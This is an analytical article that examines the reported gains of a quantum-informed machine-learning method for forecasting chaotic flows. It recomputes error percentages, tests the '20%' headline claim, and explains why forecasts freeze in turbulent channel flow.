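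The 10-qubit circuit had 120 adjustable angles and ran on an emulator. It probably learned from the reduced dataset, which has 256 frames and 128 points per trajectory. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues say only that they reduced the data "for training", not which part of QIML they mean, but according to their README, the circuit script saves its results in a folder whose name includes "128dim". The forecasting network probably worked at the full 512 points, because a 256-frame trajectory could not serve as the reference for a 500-step forecast.

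The team trained the network for 500 rounds with the prior and for 500 rounds without it. Each version then produced a 500-step rollout from a true state.

It is hard to judge how demanding a 500-step test is because Wang and colleagues do not say how many steps make up one Lyapunov time for this equation. For Kolmogorov flow, they say it is about 500. Their published autocorrelation plot shows delays in Lyapunov times, while an earlier version of the preprint showed them as fractions of the whole forecast.

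### The results

| Property | Plain Koopman model | QIML |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of stripes | Drifts upward over time | Stays close to the true pattern |
| Velocity distribution | Too many extreme values | Close match, including extremes |
| Energy spectrum | Too much energy at large scales | Close match at all scales |
| Autocorrelation | Too low at short delays | Matches the truth at short delays |
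| Joint distribution of slope and curvature | Not shown | Close match |

The stripes are the trails that moving crests leave when the team plots position against time. The plain model reproduces their general structure, but its stripes gradually drift away from the true ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to errors that accumulate without a prior to guide the network. A more specific cause could be a change in the average of $u$ along the line, which the true equation keeps constant but a neural network may not. If $u(x,t)$ solves the equation, so does $u(x-ct,\,t)+c$, so adding a constant $c$ to every value makes the whole pattern travel at speed $c$. An offset of 0.02 would move the stripes by 2 units in 100 units of time, almost a quarter of the fastest-growing wavelength.

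Sliding stripes would also help explain the autocorrelation result. As a pattern slides past a fixed point, the value there changes sooner than it should, so the autocorrelation falls too fast. A histogram prior cannot detect the sliding, because moving a pattern sideways leaves its histogram unchanged, but it could correct an offset that causes the sliding. Wang and colleagues don't report the average of $u$ in the two forecasts, so this explanation is untested.

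The errors in the distribution and the spectrum are probably related too. The energies at all wave numbers add up to half the mean of $u^2$:

$$\sum_k E(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\langle u^2\rangle$$

A forecast with too many extreme values therefore tends to have too much energy. A prior that corrects the spread of the histogram also corrects the total energy, but it contains no information about how that energy should be divided among large and small waves. The better spectrum is still stronger evidence than the better histogram, because the prior most likely trains the network to match the histogram.

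The joint distribution of slope and curvature is a harder test because it depends on how neighbouring values fit together. QIML does well on it, but Wang and colleagues compare only QIML with the truth, so the plot supports the quality of the forecast but does not show how much the prior contributed.

### The size of the gains

Compared with the plain Koopman model, the quantum-informed model reduced the mean squared error of the predicted fields by 17.25% ± 5.25% over the first 100 steps, and that of the energy spectrum by 29.36% ± 9.01%. In the tails of the distribution, where $|u|$ is above 4, the error fell by nearly two orders of magnitude.

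These figures describe squared errors, so the typical gap shrinks by less. If the mean squared error falls by a fraction $r$, its square root, the root-mean-square error, falls by

$$1-\sqrt{1-r}$$

For the field error, this is $1-\sqrt{0.8275}$, or 9.0%.

| Measure | Fall in mean squared error | Fall in root-mean-square error | Range of the latter implied by ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fields | 17.25% | 9.0% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
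| Energy spectrum | 29.36% | 16.0% | 10.8% to 21.5% |

If the tail figure is also a squared error, the typical gap there is nearly ten times smaller.

Both forms are correct, but the second is easier to interpret. If the plain model's spectrum were 10% too high at every wave number, reducing the excess to 8.4% would cut the squared error by 29%.

Another way to express the gain is as extra forecasting time. While errors are small, chaos makes the squared error grow as $e^{2t/T_\Lambda}$. If both models' errors grow at this rate, QIML reaches a given error later than the plain model by

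$$\Delta t = \frac{T_\Lambda}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-0.1725} \approx 0.09\,T_\Lambda$$

This is less than a tenth of a Lyapunov time. The estimate fails if the network's own instability drives the error growth, or if the errors level off within the first 100 steps. Wang and colleagues do not give either model's absolute error in the text, so it is unclear how close either forecast was to the truth.

### What the 17.25% measures

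In the abstract, the team describes the 17.25% as a gain in "predictive distribution accuracy", but in the results they describe it as a reduction in the error of the predicted fields. These are different quantities, because a forecast with every stripe half a wavelength out of place could have a perfect distribution and a very large field error.

The description in the results is more specific and probably correct. A limit of 100 steps makes sense for a field error, because forecasts eventually diverge from the true solution, but the team calculated the velocity distribution from all 500 steps. The size of the gain also suggests a field error. Wang and colleagues say the plain model's distribution is visibly wrong in the tails, while QIML's closely matches the true one. If QIML had narrowed the gap to the true distribution by only 9%, the two models' curves would look almost equally wrong.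 Even halving the gap would reduce its mean squared error by 75%.

The tail figure, however, probably does describe the distribution. If it were a field error, the typical gap at the highest crests and deepest troughs would have shrunk almost tenfold, while the typical gap overall shrank by 9%. This is unlikely because the crests are parts of smooth waves and should not improve so much more than the values beside them. Such a large reduction is much easier to achieve for a small probability. Suppose that 0.10% of true values lie in the tails, and that the plain model predicts 0.20% and QIML 0.11%. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.01 percentage points, so the squared error falls by a factor of 100. The improvement is real, but it concerns rare values and is little evidence of a better typical forecast.

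A 16% reduction in the typical gap from the true spectrum seems too small to match Wang and colleagues' description, in which QIML closely follows that spectrum at all wave numbers while the plain model has too much energy at large scales. They may have compared the spectra one snapshot at a time, which would include natural fluctuations that no prior could remove, but they do not give a formula. A single average also cannot support their statement that performance was superior across all energy scales, because the largest waves may dominate the average.

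### The ± values and the number of training runs

Wang and colleagues do not define the ± values in the published text or the preprint. The possible meanings differ in what they reveal about the prior:

| What ± could describe | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Spread over repeated training runs | Whether the gain survives retraining |
| Spread over test trajectories | Whether the gain depends on the starting state |
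| Spread over the first 100 steps | Whether the gain changes during the forecast |
| Uncertainty of an average | How precisely the team knows the average gain, over whichever cases it covers |

An earlier version of the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives the same 17.25% and 29.36% without ± values. If the team had later trained more networks and averaged their results, both averages would probably have changed, so they may have calculated the spread from forecasts they already had.

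Wang and colleagues also don't report the number of training runs. They describe one network with the prior and one without it. In their README, they include commands to train each part but don't mention repeated runs of the predictor. They report repeated training only for the quantum circuit, whose maximum mean discrepancy varied by less than 5% across five random starting points. This suggests that the circuit learns its target reliably, but it does not test the forecasting network.

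Repeated runs matter because a neural network starts with random weights, so even two plain Koopman models would produce different errors, and a long forecast can magnify the difference. Without knowing how large that difference usually is, nobody can tell how much of the 17.25% comes from the prior and how much from chance. The team also chose the weights of the two prior terms by trial, which gave QIML more chances of a good result than the plain model had, unless the team tuned both equally.

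The number of forecasts behind the percentages is also unclear. Wang and colleagues base the velocity distribution on 512 points and 500 steps, which they call the entire test domain. That is the size of one forecast, although the test set should contain about 120 trajectories. If the percentages also come from one forecast, they may depend heavily on its starting state, and the ± values cannot describe a spread over test trajectories.

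A stronger test would train several pairs of networks, one with the prior and one without, starting each pair from the same random weights, and compare them on every test trajectory. The average difference within pairs would measure the effect of the prior, and the spread of those differences would show whether the effect was larger than the variation from retraining.

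## Accuracy on Kolmogorov flow, and the source of the 20% figure

Kolmogorov flow is a harder test than the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, and the quantum prior helps less with it. The prior reduces the mean squared error of the predicted fields by 6.57%, compared with 17.25% for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

### The flow and the experiment

Kolmogorov flow obeys the Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid in two dimensions:

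$$\partial_t \mathbf{u} = \mathbf{F} + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} - \nabla p - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $\mathbf{F} = (F_0\sin(ky),\,0)$ a steady force. The force acts along $x$ and changes direction as $y$ increases, so it pushes neighbouring bands of fluid in opposite directions.

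If the fluid moves only along $x$, at a speed that depends only on $y$, the nonlinear term vanishes and friction balances the force:

$$u = \frac{F_0}{\nu k^2}\sin(ky)$$

This solution is a set of steady stripes. Their stability depends on the Reynolds number, $UL/\nu$ for a typical speed $U$ and length $L$, which measures the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. At the team's value of 1,000, the stripes are unstable and bend and roll up into vortices. The vortices merge and break apart chaotically while the force keeps rebuilding the stripes. Single snapshots therefore show vortices, but the stripes reappear in an average over time.

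*Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Xue and Coveney, 2025) describes the data as 40 simulated trajectories of 320 snapshots each, on a 256 by 256 grid. The team used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If the team kept trajectories whole, the test set has only four, compared with about 120 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

The predictor works on a 64 by 64 grid, which can represent at most 32 waves across the box. The simulation's original grid could represent 128, so the test leaves out the finest structures. The network has a single input channel, so it forecasts one number per point, probably the velocity along $x$, which is the quantity in the published snapshots.

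The quantum circuit had 10 qubits and 180 adjustable angles, and ran on an emulator. As before, the team trained one version of the network with the prior and one without it, each for 500 rounds. Each version then produced a rollout of 1,000 steps.

That rollout is more than three times as long as a 320-snapshot trajectory, yet Wang and colleagues say they measured the autocorrelation error against a validation trajectory over 1,000 steps. They may have used longer trajectories than the supplement lists, or snapshots closer together in time. This problem does not affect the field-error percentages, which cover only the first 100 steps.

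### What the prior improved

| Property | True flow | Plain Koopman model | QIML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshots | Coherent vortices | Vortices soon decay into disorder | Vortices last longer |
| Time-averaged velocity | Clear stripes | Disrupted stripes with noise | More organised stripes |
| Energy spectrum | Reference | Too much energy at large and medium scales | Closer at all scales |
| Velocity distribution | Sharp peak, heavy tails | Peak too low, spread too wide | Same faults, but smaller |
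| Autocorrelation | Falls to about zero | Falls to about zero, with a larger error | Falls to about zero, with a smaller error |

QIML closely matched the true velocity distribution on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. On Kolmogorov flow, it has the same faults as the plain model, but to a lesser degree. Both models predict too wide a distribution, which is consistent with the plain model's excess energy.

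QIML's map of turbulent kinetic energy is also closer to the true one, but this is weaker evidence about long-run behaviour than it may seem. The force is the same at every $x$, so a long enough time average should not vary with $x$. Wang and colleagues describe "concentrated regions of high energy" in the true map. If these are isolated patches and not bands along $x$, the average covers too little time to settle, and the map partly reflects one run.

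The team measured autocorrelation at 100 randomly chosen points. QIML's error is lower than the plain model's throughout the 1,000 steps, which suggests that its predicted flow changes at a more realistic pace. The comparison is most informative at short delays, because at long delays all the curves fluctuate around zero and even a poor model can come close to the truth. It is also unclear exactly what the team plotted, because the formula in the supplement reduces the whole autocorrelation curve to one number, but the published figure shows the error changing over time.

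### The size of the gains

Wang and colleagues report three percentages for Kolmogorov flow. Converting them to root-mean-square errors gives the reduction in the typical gap:

| Measure | Fall in mean squared error | Fall in root-mean-square error | Range of the latter implied by ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fields, first 100 steps | 6.57% ± 3.68% | 3.3% | 1.5% to 5.3% |
| Where the velocity is between −2 and 2 | 10.39% ± 4.23% | 5.3% | 3.1% to 7.6% |
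| Energy spectrum | 14.16% | 7.4% | No ± given |

The typical error in the predicted field therefore shrinks by about a thirtieth. If the plain model's velocities were off by 10% on average, QIML's would be off by about 9.7%.

The uncertainty is large compared with the gain. Wang and colleagues don't define the ± values here either. If ±3.68% is the standard deviation across forecasts, and the gains follow a bell curve, about one forecast in 27 would be worse with the prior than without it. If it is the standard error of the average, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.6% to 13.8%, which includes zero. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky result is more secure on either reading because its gain is more than three times its ± value.

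The figure for velocities between −2 and 2 has two possible meanings. Wang and colleagues introduce it as the gain in the "high-probability peak" of the distribution, so it may describe how well the model predicts the share of slow-moving fluid. It may instead be the field error at slow-moving points. In that case, the gain at the faster points must be below 6.57%, because the two groups together average 6.57%. Let $w$ be the slow points' share of the plain model's squared error, and $r$ the percentage gain at the fast points:

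$$6.57 = 10.39\,w + r\,(1-w)$$

If $w$ is above 0.63, $r$ is negative, so the prior makes predictions worse in the fast regions. The team does not report $w$. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, by contrast, the largest reported improvement was in the extremes.

A lower field error also need not mean that QIML follows the true path more closely. Once a forecast has lost all correlation with the true flow, and if both have the same mean, its mean squared error is the sum of two variances:

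$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2$$

Suppose neither forecast predicts the vortices' positions better than chance, and the plain model's variance is 20% too high while QIML's is 6% too high. Their errors are then 2.20 and 2.06 times the true variance, so QIML scores 6.4% better without locating the vortices any better. Some of the published gain could come from this effect, because the plain model does have too much energy. How much depends on how far the forecasts have diverged within 100 steps.

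### Two values for the Lyapunov time

Wang and colleagues give conflicting figures for the Lyapunov time, which measures how quickly the flow becomes unpredictable. In the main text, they put it at about 500 steps. In the caption to the early snapshots, however, they say the sequence ends at 0.20 Lyapunov times, and in the text they describe that sequence as a 20-step rollout, which implies a Lyapunov time of 100 steps.

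| Quantity | If the Lyapunov time is 500 steps | If it is 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the 100-step score | 0.2 Lyapunov times | 1 Lyapunov time |
| Growth of a small error over 100 steps | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Length of the 1,000-step rollout | 2 Lyapunov times | 10 Lyapunov times |
| Growth of a small error over 1,000 steps | 7.4-fold | Until it is as large as the flow |
| Extra forecasting time from the 6.57% gain | 17 steps | 3 steps |

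The last row uses the same formula as for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and assumes that chaos alone drives the growth of errors.

With the longer Lyapunov time, the 100-step score mostly measures the network's own errors, since chaos has barely begun to amplify them. The 1,000-step rollout is then a short test of long-run statistics, because a perfect model that started with a 1% error would be only about 7% wrong at the end. With the shorter Lyapunov time, the 100-step score covers about as much of the flow's trajectory as a reasonably good model could follow, and the 1,000-step rollout is long enough to be a serious test of stability.

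The two values may come from a mistake in the figure's description. The figure has six snapshots, labelled 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20 Lyapunov times. If 20 steps is the interval between snapshots, not the length of the whole sequence, each interval is 20/500, or 0.04, as labelled. The sequence would then cover 100 steps, the same span the field-error score covers. This makes 500 the more likely value.

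The Lyapunov time of 500 steps may not be accurate for this dataset. Wang and colleagues cite Kochkov and colleagues for that figure but trace the data to Chandler and Kerswell. The number of steps in a Lyapunov time depends on the time between snapshots, which the supplement's description of the dataset does not include.

With either value, chaos cannot explain why the plain model's vortices break down so early. Over the whole sequence of snapshots, chaos would amplify a small error by only about 22%. Most of the error must come from the network, so a better-trained classical model could improve on the baseline without any prior.

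### All the published gains

The Kolmogorov results are the last of the percentages that a headline figure could come from. An early version of the preprint by Wang and colleagues describes the same comparisons without percentage gains, so the team added the percentages later.

| System | Measure | Fall in mean squared error | Steps covered | Device for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Predicted fields | 17.25% ± 5.25% | First 100 of 500 | Emulator |
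| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Tails of the distribution | Nearly 99% ("nearly two orders of magnitude") | Not stated | Emulator |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Energy spectrum | 29.36% ± 9.01% | Not stated | Emulator |
| Kolmogorov flow | Predicted fields | 6.57% ± 3.68% | First 100 of 1,000 | Emulator |
| Kolmogorov flow | Velocities between −2 and 2 | 10.39% ± 4.23% | Not stated separately | Emulator |
| Kolmogorov flow | Energy spectrum | 14.16% | Not stated | Emulator |
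| Channel flow | No comparable percentage | – | – | Emulator and IQM Garnet |

None of these figures is 20%. The nearest figures above and below it are the field and spectrum gains for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the easiest of the three systems. Both Kolmogorov averages are well below 20%.

The team obtained all of the percentages without using a quantum processor. Coveney told Highfield that the quantum contribution to predicting turbulence was "visible, measurable, and delivered on actual quantum hardware". His statement can apply only to channel flow, the one system for which the team used real quantum hardware. An ordinary computer can produce the priors behind all the measured gains in the table.

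### Where "about a fifth" could come from

Wang and colleagues do not explain the 20% figure in the paper. An interview with the team, IQM's *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can’t Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026), also gives an improvement of "around a fifth compared to classical AI" for the study as a whole, again without a calculation. Highfield instead keeps the abstract's "up to", which makes clear that its percentages are the best results, not typical ones.

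Several simple calculations give a number near 20%:

| Calculation from the published figures | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the two field gains | 11.9% |
| Average of all four field and spectrum gains | 16.8% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky field gain, as published | 17.25% |
| The same gain, expressed as the plain model's extra error relative to QIML | 20.8% |
| Average of the two spectrum gains | 21.8% |
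| Average of the two percentages in the abstract | 23.3% |

The fourth row changes only the baseline, from the plain model's error to QIML's. If the plain model's error is 100, QIML's is 82.75, and 100 is 20.8% more than 82.75. This is the closest figure to 20%, but a writer could just as easily have rounded 17.25% up or picked a round number between 17% and 29%. The published evidence is not enough to determine which of these happened.

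"A fifth more accurate" is therefore a loose description of the best results. None of the four field and spectrum gains reaches the 36% reduction in mean squared error needed to make the typical error a fifth smaller ($1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$), which is how many readers would understand the phrase. The percentages also compare QIML only with the plain Koopman model, and the team gives no such figures for the other competing models. Readers of IQM's version could wrongly conclude that QIML beat classical AI in general by a fifth.

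The prior reduced the mean squared error of early forecasts by about 17% in the simplest system and 7% in a two-dimensional flow, which is more precise than the headline figure of 20%.

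## Stability in turbulent channel flow

The claim that QIML stays stable for longer is based mainly on turbulent channel flow, the only system for which the UCL team trained a prior on a real quantum processor. Wang and colleagues report that the forecast fails without the prior but not with it. In the failed predictions, which their abstract calls "unstable", the flow stopped changing; the velocities did not grow out of control.

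### Why engineers need artificial turbulence

In a channel flow, a constant force pushes fluid between two parallel walls. Fluid touching the walls stands still, and fluid halfway between them moves fastest. The friction Reynolds number describes how turbulent the flow is:

$$Re_\tau = \frac{u_\tau\,\delta}{\nu}$$

The UCL team used a friction Reynolds number, $u_\tau\delta/\nu$, of 180, which is low for turbulence and common in benchmarks. Here $\delta$ is half the distance between the walls, $\nu$ is the viscosity, and $u_\tau$ is the friction velocity, a speed calculated from the drag on the walls. Researchers usually measure the distance $y$ from the wall in wall units, $y^+ = y\,u_\tau/\nu$, so the centre of this channel is at $y^+ = 180$. The team also gives an ordinary Reynolds number of 3,250. If that number uses the half-height and the speed at the centre, the fluid there moves at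 $3{,}250/180 \approx 18$ times the friction velocity.

Many engineering simulations cover only part of a flow, such as the air around one building. Fluid then enters through an artificial boundary, and the program needs a velocity for every point of this inlet at every moment. Fukami, Nabae and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic turbulent inflow generator using machine learning*, describe the usual ways to supply one:

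- Smooth flow with small disturbances becomes turbulent by itself, but only after a long stretch of channel that the computer also has to simulate.
- Random fluctuations are cheap to add to an average flow, but they die out quickly unless their spectrum resembles that of real turbulence.
- A second "driver" simulation can produce real turbulence for the inlet. It adds to the cost, and because its ends join up, the same eddies come round again at regular intervals.

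A trained network could replace the driver simulation, which gives UCL's choice of test a practical purpose. Fukami and colleagues built a purely classical network of this kind for the same flow, at the same friction Reynolds number, eight years before the UCL paper. *Deep unsupervised learning of turbulence for inflow generation at various Reynolds numbers* (2019) used another classical method, a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic samples by competing with a second network that tries to detect fakes. *A machine-learned probability distribution in the phase space of turbulent channel flow* (2026) also names inflow as a possible use.

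### The simulated data

The team generated its data with the lattice Boltzmann method, which represents a fluid as groups of particles that hop between grid points and collide. If $f_i$ is the amount of fluid moving in direction $\mathbf{c}_i$, the basic version of the method updates it by

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}_i\Delta t,\;t+\Delta t) = f_i(\mathbf{x},t) - \frac{1}{\tau}\left[f_i(\mathbf{x},t) - f_i^{\mathrm{eq}}(\mathbf{x},t)\right]$$

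The left side moves each group to the next grid point. The bracket pulls the groups towards their local equilibrium $f_i^{\mathrm{eq}}$ at a rate set by $\tau$, and this rate determines the viscosity. Adding up the groups at a point gives the density and velocity there. The team added extra viscosity to represent eddies smaller than the grid spacing.

The grid had 1,024 points along the stream, 192 between the walls and 192 across the channel. According to the supplement by Wang and colleagues, the fluid started at rest with a solid block in its path to stir it up. The team ran the simulation for 50 domain-through times, each being the time fluid needs to cross the whole domain, then removed the block and ran it for another 50 before collecting data. They ran three independent simulations and checked the average velocity and the strength of the fluctuations against a published benchmark.

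The predictor's data come from a cross-section halfway along the channel. The team stored the data at 192 by 192 points and reduced them to 64 by 64 for training. Each cell of the reduced grid is 360/64, or 5.6, wall units high. The fluctuations are strongest about 15 wall units from each wall, in the third row of cells, so the training data resolve the most energetic part of the flow very coarsely.

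The sources are inconsistent about the orientation of this cross-section. Its stored size and position fit a plane across the stream, which an inlet also requires. But the main text calls it the x–y plane, and the supplement uses x for the direction of the stream, so the plane would run along the stream. In their June 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues also measure distances along the stream in channel-flow data that they attribute to the first paper, and a plane across the stream contains no such distances.

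### Why a cross-section has no equation of its own

Let $x$ point along the stream, $y$ from wall to wall and $z$ across the channel, with velocities $u$, $v$ and $w$. The equation for the streamwise velocity, with the density set to 1, is

$$\partial_t u = F - \partial_x p + \nu\nabla^2 u - u\,\partial_x u - v\,\partial_y u - w\,\partial_z u$$

A snapshot of a plane across the stream shows how the velocity changes with $y$ and $z$, but not with $x$. The term $u\,\partial_x u$ describes fluid arriving from upstream, and in a fast stream it accounts for much of the change at a fixed plane. An eddy just upstream does not appear in a snapshot until it reaches the plane. Two identical snapshots can therefore be followed by different ones, so no equation that uses only the current snapshot can determine the next.

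Part of the missing information is recoverable from the other velocity components. The fluid is incompressible, so

$$\partial_x u = -\partial_y v - \partial_z w$$

A network that receives all three velocity components could in principle calculate $u\,\partial_x u$ from a single plane, but it would still lack the pressure gradient and a small viscous term. Fukami and colleagues gave their network all three components and the pressure. The UCL network has one input channel, so it probably receives only the streamwise velocity, which would make its task harder than forecasting a cross-section needs to be.

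### Training the prior on a quantum processor

The hardware prior used 10 of the 20 qubits on IQM's Garnet chip, which the team accessed through the company's Resonance cloud service. The team took 20,000 shots in each training round, the maximum the supplement lists for one circuit on this chip. The total quantum runtime was under 11 hours, according to the supplement.

An earlier attempt on IQM's 16-qubit Sirius chip converged poorly. Wang and colleagues blame the chip's lower fidelity and its limited connections between qubits.

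| Property (median) | Sirius | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a controlled-Z gate | 98.27% | 99.29% |
| Accuracy of a rotation | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| Time before a qubit loses its energy | 29 µs | 39 µs |
| Time before it loses its phase (echo test) | 30 µs | 17 µs |

Garnet's phase memory is shorter, but its two-qubit gates make fewer than half as many errors. This difference builds up over a circuit. The hardware circuit had about 240 angles, or 8 layers at three angles per qubit. Linking 10 qubits in a row takes 9 controlled-Z gates per layer, or 72 in total. The chance that none of them fails is

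$$0.9929^{72} \approx 60\% \text{ on Garnet}, \qquad 0.9827^{72} \approx 28\% \text{ on Sirius}$$

These figures leave out errors in rotations and measurement, and the extra operations that Sirius needs to bring distant qubits together. They support Coveney's remark to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that gate fidelity and measurement precision matter more for QIML than the number of qubits.

The team made several other changes to cope with noise. It reduced the histogram from 1,024 bins to 256, which puts more shots in each bin. For a bin of average size, the random error in the count is about one divided by the square root of the count:

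| Bins | Shots | Average count per bin | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 20 | 23% |
| 256 | 20,000 | 78 | 11% |
| 256 | 8,000 | 31 | 18% |

Wang and colleagues found that using 8,000 shots made less than 5% difference to performance, but they do not say which measure of performance they used or whether they ran the test on the chip or on an emulator. A small effect is plausible, since the network only needs the general shape of the distribution. However, they state in the supplement that high-resolution distributions withstand circuit noise better than low-resolution ones, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to use fewer bins.

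Measurement adds its own errors. If each qubit were misread 2% of the time, all ten would be read correctly in only 82% of shots. The team corrected for this with a tool called M3, which measures how often qubits are misread and adjusts the counts. It also averaged repeated trials and discarded rounds in which too many shots came out as all zeros or all ones. Two common optimisers, Adam and COBYLA, gave noisy distributions, while L-BFGS worked much better in combination with M3.

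The number of training rounds is uncertain even for the hardware run. The supplement's passage on error correction supports the published figure of 50, but the supplement also gives a range of 400 to 500 for "all simulations and experiments". The eleven-hour runtime doesn't resolve this, because it allows 13 minutes per round for 50 rounds or 79 seconds per round for 500, and either could be enough.

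The supplement's storage figures assume one circuit per snapshot, 595 in all, and include a total file size for Garnet. At 11 hours each, training all of them on the chip would take about nine months. If all 595 shared the 11-hour runtime, each would get 67 seconds, or 1.3 seconds per round even with only 50 rounds. The team more likely trained one circuit, or a few, on the chip and calculated the file size for the full set.

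### The extra peak loss

For channel flow, the supplement adds a fifth term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{peak}} = \left|\mathrm{TopK}(\hat{q}) - \mathrm{TopK}(p_\theta)\right|^2$$

TopK selects the $K$ fullest bins of a histogram. The term penalises a prediction whose main peaks differ from those of the prior. Peaks matter in this flow because the velocity changes little over the broad middle of the channel, so much of the fluid moves at similar speeds.

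If the loss term compares only the heights of the fullest bins, it can miss a peak in the wrong place. For example, histograms with bin values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 peak at opposite ends, but the two fullest bins hold 0.5 and 0.3 in both, so the term is zero. The Kullback–Leibler and maximum mean discrepancy terms would have to correct the position.

The peak loss also complicates the comparison with the other two systems. The supplement describes it as an addition for "some cases (TCF)", meaning turbulent channel flow. Wang and colleagues do not report a channel-flow run that used the prior without the peak loss, so how much the peak loss contributed to the improvement is unknown.

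### What happened over 1,000 steps

The team compared a network without a prior, one with a prior from an emulator, and one with the prior from Garnet. The team trained each network for 500 rounds and then ran it for 1,000 steps.

| Property | No prior | Emulator prior | Hardware prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent kinetic energy | Close to zero everywhere | Close to the true pattern | Close to the true pattern |
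| Time-averaged velocity map | Small-scale noise | Close match | Close match |
| Energy spectrum | Wrong at small scales | Closer at all scales | Closer at all scales |
| Velocity distribution | Main peak has wrong position and height | Nearly perfect match | Peak slightly too low and slightly displaced |
| Normalised velocity error | Peaks above 10% | Mostly below 4% | Lower and smoother still |
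| Average velocity at each distance from the wall | Good match | Good match | Good match |

The main evidence is the turbulent kinetic energy, which was near zero for the forecast without a prior. This means that successive predictions hardly differed. Wang and colleagues describe this forecast as "almost static", and in the terms used by Dai and colleagues, it froze. Both forecasts with a prior kept fluctuating, most strongly near the walls, as the true flow does.

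The noise in the time-averaged map is probably another sign of freezing. Averaging many different snapshots smooths out their individual eddies. If the snapshots are nearly the same, any errors in them remain in the average.

The last row of the table shows how little the average profile reveals. Outside a thin layer at the wall, the average velocity in a turbulent channel roughly follows the log law,

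$$u^+ = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln y^+ + B$$

where $u^+$ is the velocity divided by the friction velocity, and $\kappa \approx 0.4$ and $B \approx 5$ are measured constants. All the models reproduced this profile, including the frozen one.

No real fluid could behave like that frozen forecast. Turbulence slows the middle of the stream by carrying momentum towards the walls. Without it, the same driving force would produce a smooth parabolic profile,

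$$u^+ = y^+ - \frac{(y^+)^2}{2\,Re_\tau}$$

which reaches 90 at the centre, five times the turbulent value of about 18. The network had kept the average effect of the turbulence while losing the turbulence itself. This would make it useless as an inlet, because the simulation downstream would receive no eddies.

### Why the forecast freezes, and how a prior could help

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to accumulated errors. The training loss suggests a more specific mechanism. Let $a_t$ be the strength of one fluctuation at step $t$, and suppose that the true flow follows

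$$a_{t+1} = \rho\,a_t + \xi_t$$

where $\rho$ is slightly below 1 and $\xi_t$ is the part that arrives from upstream and that the snapshot doesn't show. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is $\rho\,a_t$, since the best guess for $\xi_t$ is its average, zero. In the real flow, new eddies replace what fades. In a rollout nothing replaces it, and after $n$ steps the fluctuation has shrunk to $\rho^n a_0$. With $\rho = 0.99$, 37% is left after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. A network can therefore be nearly perfect at predicting one step and still lose all its turbulence, while its average flow remains correct.

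A prior on the velocity distribution helps counter the weakening of fluctuations, because a prediction with weakened fluctuations has too narrow a distribution. The correction at each step is small, but it is repeated a thousand times over a rollout. The prior does not describe how the flow changes over time, so the network still has to learn that from the snapshots.

The follow-up suggests that the velocity distribution changes little when a forecast freezes. In new simulator-based runs, Wang and colleagues again found that the network without a prior collapsed, this time to what they call a near-laminar state. Its distribution of speeds was still fairly accurate, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of 0.06. This is probably because most of the variation in speed comes from the difference between the walls and the centre, which a frozen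 forecast preserves. A prior for single points, like the one in the original paper, was enough to restore the turbulence near the walls. A prior that also constrained pairs of points cut the distance from 0.06 to 0.003 and the error in the logarithm of the energy spectrum from 0.20 to 0.05.

### What the error maps measure

Errors peak at values "exceeding 10%" for the network without a prior and are below 4% over most of the area for the network with one. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference because only the first is a peak. Wang and colleagues do not give an average error for either network.

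They also don't say whether the maps show the error at one moment or in the time-averaged flow. The size of the errors suggests the average, or an early moment. In benchmark simulations of this flow, the fluctuations are about 0.8 friction velocities at the centre and up to 2.7 near the walls, compared with an average velocity of 18 at the centre. Two realistic but unrelated flows would differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or at least 6% of the central velocity over nearly all of the channel. A late forecast that still had realistic turbulence could not stay below 4% unless it had followed the true flow for hundreds of steps. At that stage, a constant forecast of the average flow would have smaller errors than a realistic forecast that had diverged from the true flow. The maps are reasonable evidence that the prior improves the average velocity, but little evidence about long-term prediction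 of individual eddies.

### Emulator against hardware

The two priors differ in more than the noise of the chip:

| | Emulator | Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 15 | 10 |
| Adjustable angles | 240 or about 300 | About 240 |
| Possible bit-strings | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Histogram bins | Up to 32,768 | 256 |
| Gate and readout errors | None | Present |

The hardware prior led to a lower error in the velocity map but a worse velocity distribution. The worse distribution is easier to explain, since gate errors tend to flatten a distribution and lower its peak, and wide bins can shift it. The lower map error has no obvious cause. Coarser bins may have left the network freer to match the snapshots, or the two networks may have differed by chance. Training both networks several times, on priors with the same number of qubits and bins, would separate these possibilities.

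The experiment shows that a present-day chip can produce a usable prior despite its errors. It gives no evidence that the chip contributed anything an emulator could not, because the noise-free emulator prior also kept the flow moving and matched the velocity distribution better. This comparison does not address whether a conventional network could supply the prior instead.

### A 1,000-step forecast and a 595-snapshot record

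The supplement describes the full channel-flow sequence as 595 snapshots, so a 1,000-step forecast is longer than the whole record. The team split its snapshots 80:10:10, which would leave about 476 for training and 60 each for validation and testing.

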